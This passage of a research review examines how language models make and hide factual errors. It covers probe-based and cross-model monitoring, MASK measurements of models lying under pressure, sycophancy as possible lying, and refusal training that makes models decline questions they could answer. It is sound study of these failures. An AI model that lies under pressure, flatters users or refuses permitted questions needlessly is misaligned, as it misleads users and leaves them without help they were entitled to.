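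Pairing models from different families made little difference to false agreement. When one kind of probe was used to judge the claims, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, it was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine frontier models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

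Using probes to read the models' internal states instead of their answers helped more, but for a different reason. When the researchers set both methods to accept the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3% with the answers and 9.1% with the probes. Nearly all of this reduction came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers. The comparison favoured the probes because they had learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any.

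When the more accurate probe was wrong, the second probe disagreed with it only about 40% of the time. This is much worse than the 72–83% implied by *HACK*, partly because the task is different. When the only choices are true and false, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. The claims also included facts that neither model knew and misconceptions that both may have had.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. They show each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two models that both do so share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found 30–78% of the models' shared errors this way, depending on the dataset.

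The check misses the remaining errors because they contain no contradiction. In many of them, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if they shared a firm misconception. Contradictions are more likely when a model has no stored fact that rules out either claim, so the check is probably better at detecting ignorance than firm misconceptions.

The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that two models accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones. Using both models' internal states gave no improvement over using the better model's alone. An ordinary truth probe did better on familiar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.90. The detector's weak transfer limits its use for monitoring unfamiliar topics.

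### Checking a source

A reliable source doesn't depend on what any model has learned, so it should be able to expose both missing facts and shared misconceptions, but the direct evidence is limited. Kim and colleagues re-tested three methods that add outside knowledge, and as a group these methods corrected about 20% of confabulations. Methods that only compared, reworded or adjusted the model's own answers corrected almost none. The three methods still corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations, perhaps because the material they added often didn't contain the missing fact.

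A source can also introduce an error, since models sometimes abandon a right answer when a source contradicts it. A monitor can reduce this risk by comparing the model's original answer with the source instead of adding the source to the prompt and asking the model to answer again. The monitor still has to find the right passage and interpret it correctly.

The final table compares the four checks on each kind of error. Each entry gives the expected performance, followed by the strength of the evidence. "Strong" means several direct tests agree, "moderate" means one good direct test or several indirect ones, and "weak" means the entry is mostly an inference.

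| Error | Internal probe | Output confidence | Asking again | Outside check | Most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact with no strong association (Portland) | Good; strong | Good; moderate | Good if answers vary; moderate | Source good, similar model limited; weak | Probe or confidence |
| Misleading association (Chicago) | Poor; moderate | Near chance; moderate | Poor; weak | Source probably good; weak | Source |
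| Known fact lost after a small change of prompt (Arctic fox) | Fair; moderate | Fair, but misses confident errors; moderate | Good with a different prompt; moderate | Second model good if it knows the fact; moderate | Different prompt or second model |
| False claim in the prompt (Lyon) | Uncertain; weak | Uncertain; weak | Good if the claim is removed and the model knows the fact; moderate | Good if the checker doesn't see the claim; weak | Same question without the claim |
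| Misconception shared by many models (broken mirror) | Poor; moderate | Poor; weak | Poor; moderate | Second model poor; moderate. Source probably good; weak | Source |

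## Can training make a model honest about both?

Training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but it then also declines some questions it would have answered correctly. Training can also make a model harder to sway with a wrong opinion. Training has helped less with wrong answers that come from strong associations, because models have trouble telling those answers apart from their correct ones.

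### Honesty and truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties. A truthful system states only what is true, an honest one states only what it believes, and an undeluded one believes only what is true. For every claim $S$:

$$\text{truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

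$$\text{undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A model that is honest and has no false beliefs must also be truthful, but honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. A model that has learned that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is honest when it says so, even though the claim is false.

The definition of honesty also makes an answer dishonest when the model has no belief about the question. If a model has no belief about where Brenda Johnston was born, then "Portland" is a claim it doesn't believe, so the answer is dishonest even though the model isn't hiding a birthplace it knows.

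Whether a model is honest depends on what counts as its belief. Evans and colleagues suggest that a good method of assigning beliefs would predict what the system does when it acts competently and correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. They thought it unclear whether GPT-3 had any beliefs. They preferred standards of truthfulness to standards of honesty alone, partly because a model rewarded both for a false statement and for honesty can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Careless honesty training could therefore turn a tempting mistake into a firm misconception.

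In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that honesty is more than saying what one believes. They borrow an example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary had a date with Valentino the night before, but she replies, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks. Her reply is dishonest even though she believes what she says.

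On their account, an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person reason to trust the speaker to cooperate. So whether a statement is honest depends partly on whether the listener would rely on it if they had the speaker's evidence. Answering "Portland" without a hedge fails this test whatever the model believes, because so little evidence supports it. However, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think honesty applies only to systems we can aptly treat as persons, which may exclude current models.

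### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A model that learns more facts will score better on most tests of truthfulness without becoming more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two with about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. The model responds to a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false.
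2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model about the same claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
3. Another language model works out what each response implies about the claim, and a program compares the results.

A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and the belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers from a model with no consistent belief. An invented birthplace would therefore not be a lie by this definition, although it is dishonest by the stricter definition in *Truthful AI*.

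Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now old. Among the ten they list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more factually accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

"Lie" may be too strong a word for some of these answers. The researchers define lying as requiring an intent to mislead, but they built that intent into the scenarios and did not test for it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of prompt, which include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and requests for disinformation. A model that complies may just be following instructions. The honesty score also counts evasion as not lying, so a model that always evaded would get a perfect score.

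Ren and colleagues excluded prompts from *MASK* that might change what the model believes, such as those with the phrase "new evidence suggests." A distractor in a tempting mistake may change the model's beliefs, so results on *MASK* may not apply to tempting mistakes.

### Is an error on a known fact dishonest?

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call a model's errors on facts it knows "dishonest", citing *Truthful AI*, because the answer doesn't match the model's internal knowledge. By this standard, Llama was dishonest when it changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. One could also call the change a slip, like saying "Tuesday" when you mean "Thursday".

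To show that the answer was dishonest, researchers would need evidence that the model still held the right belief when it gave the wrong answer. Six right answers to a different prompt don't establish this. A better test would ask a follow-up question in the same conversation. For example, if a user insists that the capital of France is Lyon and the model agrees, the researcher could ask for directions from the south of France to the capital. Directions to Paris would suggest that the model still believed Paris was the capital.

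To call the answer a lie, researchers also need evidence of intent. For example, the model might give the wrong answer when a falsehood would serve some goal, and the right one when researchers remove the goal but change nothing else in the prompt.

The errors in *HACK* look more like slips. Many of the prompts asked for accuracy, and nothing in them made the Arctic fox a more useful answer than the polar bear. The layer-by-layer evidence on sycophancy also fits poorly with the idea that a model settles on the right answer and then hides it, because the right answer usually does not rank first at any layer, at least as far as the logit lens can detect.

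Sycophancy is a harder case because *Truthful AI* also defines an AI "lie" without reference to belief or intent. Evans and colleagues use the term for a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. A sycophantic answer changes with the user's stated opinion, even though the facts stay the same. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how flaws in human feedback can lead training to favour agreement over correctness. When sycophancy arises this way, it comes close to a lie under that definition.

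But base models, which have had no such training, gave in at least as often in most of Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparisons. A model that is unsure may also have good reason to defer to the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how conformity varies with the model's uncertainty, whereas some earlier work counts any change from the first answer as sycophancy.

A model's own report doesn't settle whether an error was a lie or a slip. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been honest, using a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure to lie. Its reports matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had marked as clearly honest or clearly lying. This supports the labels, but a model that had slipped could also notice its error when asked again. Most errors in *HACK* seem better described as slips, because there is evidence of knowledge but little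 evidence of a motive to lie.

### Training a model to refuse

The most direct way to teach a model to admit ignorance is to train it on questions it gets wrong, with a refusal as the target answer. Cheang and colleagues took 1,000 of Llama 3 8B's unassociated errors, paired them with ten standard refusals, and mixed in 1,000 correct answers, unchanged. They then tested the model on 200 new examples of each kind.

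The trained model declined 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It declined questions it had answered correctly about as often (29.5%).

Training on associated errors worked badly. The model declined only 33% of new errors even of the same kind, and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the internal states behind associated errors and those behind correct answers, because the model had to learn to treat very similar states in opposite ways. This is plausible, but the experiment used one fairly small model, and more examples might have helped.

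If the same rates held across all 12,293 of Llama's answers and the remaining answers stayed the same, the first kind of training would make the model withhold about 6,400 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones. The share of right answers among those it gave would rise from 29% to about 51%. But associated errors would make up about 43% of its wrong answers, up from 16%, so the remaining errors would be harder to detect on average.

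Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with delusions, or unusually confident errors. They replaced wrong answers with "I don't know" and trained models on varying proportions of these examples. The models were still less likely to decline questions that had produced delusions than questions that had produced other errors. Both results would follow if refusal training mainly teaches a model to decline when it is unsure.

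Training on confident errors about facts the model knows can help a little. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe to decide when a model should abstain, and raised the share of these errors in the probe's training data to 65%. The probe did 1–5% better on such errors than existing general-purpose methods. Abstaining is only second best here, since the model could have given the right answer.

### Making wrong answers cost more than silence

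Ordinary grading discourages models from admitting ignorance. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated base model must make errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Roughly, if 20% of its training examples about birthdays are about people whose birthdays appear only once, it will give a wrong birthday at least 20% of the time. These are ignorant mistakes, and a model that can decline to answer doesn't have to make them. They treat popular misconceptions as a separate problem, in which the model copies errors from its training text.

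Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the cost as 2 at this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

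Suppose a model believes "Portland" is 30% likely to be right. The expected score for answering is $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$, so the model should decline. Under ordinary grading, it would score 0.3 on average and should guess. If it believes "Chicago" is 90% likely to be right, the expected score is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, so it should answer. But if such answers are right only 40% of the time, the true expected score is $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$. The rule makes the model withhold the guess, but the model still gives the misled answer because its confidence is too high.

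### Would training correct the confidence?

The score depends on what is true, not on what the model believes, so training on it would penalize answers like Chicago. The model could learn to withhold these answers only if it could distinguish them from answers it is right to be confident in.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions. It gets 76 of 80 plain questions right and 8 of 20 misleading ones. At $t = 0.75$, where each wrong answer loses 3 points, answering everything earns $84 - 16 \times 3 = 36$ points. Answering only the plain questions earns $76 - 4 \times 3 = 64$. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, its best policy is to answer everything, even though it loses points overall on the misleading questions. If half the questions were misleading, its best policy would be to decline every question, including many it would have got right.

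This distinction should be easier to learn when the distractor is in the prompt. "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon" is a visible cue, and training can teach the model to respond to it differently. A misleading association may leave no such cue. Cheang and colleagues' probes detected only weak signs of associated errors in the internal states, so the model may have little information from which to learn the distinction.

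Experiments confirm that scoring affects how often models decline to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training favours those with higher rewards. When the reward only distinguished right from wrong, the model almost stopped abstaining. It kept abstaining on some questions when a right answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1. Kalai and colleagues' rule gives the same rewards at $t = 0.5$.

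*TIAR* (2026) describes a variant in which the user sets a risk score $t$ and the reward for abstaining becomes $2t - 1$. If right and wrong answers still earn 1 and −1, the model does best by answering only when $p$ is greater than $t$, as under Kalai and colleagues' rule.

Training of this kind can also make a model abstain too often. In *KARL* (2026), this happened early in training with fixed three-way rewards, and the model did not recover. The method learns by comparing several responses to the same question, so if every response is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

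To show that training has made a model honest about both kinds of mistake, researchers would have to report the two kinds separately, with the same measure of knowledge before and after training. A fall in the overall number of wrong answers isn't enough, because one kind can account for most of it. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain came from unassociated errors.

### The objection that calibration can't repair a false picture

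In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that better calibration doesn't fix the deeper problem of a faulty internal picture of the world. They imagine an agent on a web page whose internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would avoid a false claim by saying it wasn't sure how to finish, but it would still fail the task.

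The objection that abstention adds no knowledge is correct. But an agent that admits it is unsure is still more honest than one that invents a button, and the user can then look for the button. The objection matters more when the model is confident. A model with a firm misconception has to become less sure of it before a scoring rule can make it decline to answer, and even then it hasn't learned the truth.

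Good calibration also doesn't prevent every confident error. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted associations, it would be sensible for the model to keep giving the usual city at $t = 0.75$, because that answer was right about 90% of the time. To avoid the remaining errors, the model would need information about the particular person.

Liu and colleagues distinguish a false picture of the world from an incentive error, in which a model may represent its uncertainty internally but has learned to sound confident. Scoring rules are suited to correcting incentive errors, while correcting a false picture requires better information, either in the weights or in the prompt.

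### Teaching the missing facts

Training a model on facts it lacks, an obvious remedy for ignorance, can make it more likely to invent others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched what it already knew, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

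*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two earlier findings that suggest why. In one, models responded to unfamiliar questions the way they had been fine-tuned to respond to unfamiliar examples. A model trained to give specific answers about people it doesn't know may therefore do the same for other unfamiliar people, whereas a model trained to refuse would learn to decline. In the other, learning a new fact made its answer more probable even in irrelevant contexts, so teaching a model facts it lacks could also give it new tempting wrong answers to other questions.

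Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models became overconfident in wrong predictions as soon as they began to acquire knowledge. Fine-tuning models on facts about new people quickly reduced their performance on people they already knew, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old examples into the training data only partly prevented this. Fu and colleagues similarly found that most models became worse at judging what they knew after learning new facts.

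These risks are a reason to supply rare facts through a search tool or document and to use fine-tuning mainly to improve how the model uses what it already knows. But Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

### Training a model to resist pressure

When the distractor is a user's opinion, researchers can train a model to answer as it would have without the opinion. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One trained the model to keep its outputs the same when irrelevant cues appeared in the prompt, and the other trained it to keep its internal activations the same. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well.

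Consistency training suits tempting mistakes about facts the model knows, because it restores an answer the model can already give. It doesn't help when the model doesn't know the answer. If the model would have wrongly said "Portland" without seeing the user's opinion, consistency training teaches it to keep saying "Portland".

A model that learns to resist every contradiction may also ignore good evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin and Fox, 2026) therefore distinguishes giving up a correct answer under pressure from ignoring information in the prompt. Mohsin and Fox argue that a single reward mixes up these two failures, so they split it into five parts, including resistance to pressure, use of the context and factual correctness. Their training reduced sycophancy towards answers suggested in the prompt by up to 17 percentage points, although it had not included that form of pressure.

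Neither result shows how the training works inside the model. The training might weaken the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found, or change how later layers use those heads' signal.

Training for honesty in general has had more modest effects. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 models to bring their internal states closer to those produced by an instruction to be honest. Honesty scores on *MASK* rose by 6.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Just adding an instruction to be honest raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%, respectively. These models are small and old, and the higher scores could partly reflect more evasion.

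### Admitting an error afterwards

A model could also learn to correct itself after answering. GPT-4o's self-reports suggest that a model can often recognise a false statement once the pressure is gone, so training could reward it for admitting the error without being asked. The reward for the admission would have to be separate from the reward for the original answer. Otherwise the model would lose points by admitting an error that the grader had missed.

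Such training should work best when the model knows the fact, because it can compare its answer with what it has stored. If it invented the answer, it could honestly admit only that it had guessed. Misconceptions would be hardest to correct this way, since the model's second judgement is likely to repeat the first, as often happened when Xu and colleagues asked models to reflect on their delusions.

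Reasoning before the answer is better suited to facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly, because a model that retrieves the fact has nothing to admit. In Calderon and colleagues' work, thinking models recovered many such facts.

### The price of needless refusals

The value of a refusal policy depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Xu and colleagues filtered answers from Llama 3.1 8B without retraining the model, keeping an answer only if enough of three other models supported it. In a separate test, they gave Llama 20 relevant passages for each question. The table shows their results, with an added score per 100 questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule at $t = 0.75$, which deducts 3 points for each wrong answer.

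| Method on TriviaQA | Right | Wrong | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 69.3% | 28.8% | −17.1 |
| At least one other model agrees | 58.8% | 12.0% | 22.8 |
| At least two agree | 47.2% | 6.3% | 28.3 |
| All three agree | 31.1% | 2.7% | 23.0 |
| Llama with retrieved passages | 88.2% | 9.5% | 59.7 |

The strictest vote removed nine in ten wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. At this threshold, requiring two models to agree scored better than requiring three. Under ordinary grading, every vote scored worse than letting Llama answer alone. Retrieval was the only method in the table that both added right answers and removed wrong ones. It reduced delusions about as much as other errors (65% and 68%).

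The trade-off also depends on which questions people ask. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training would withhold about six wrong answers for every right one across the whole dataset. For the most popular people, about whom Llama was right more often, the same refusal rates would withhold about two wrong answers for every right one. Refusal training is therefore most useful for obscure subjects, where most errors are ignorant. On familiar subjects, it withholds more right answers for each wrong one and does little to prevent associated errors, which are more common there.
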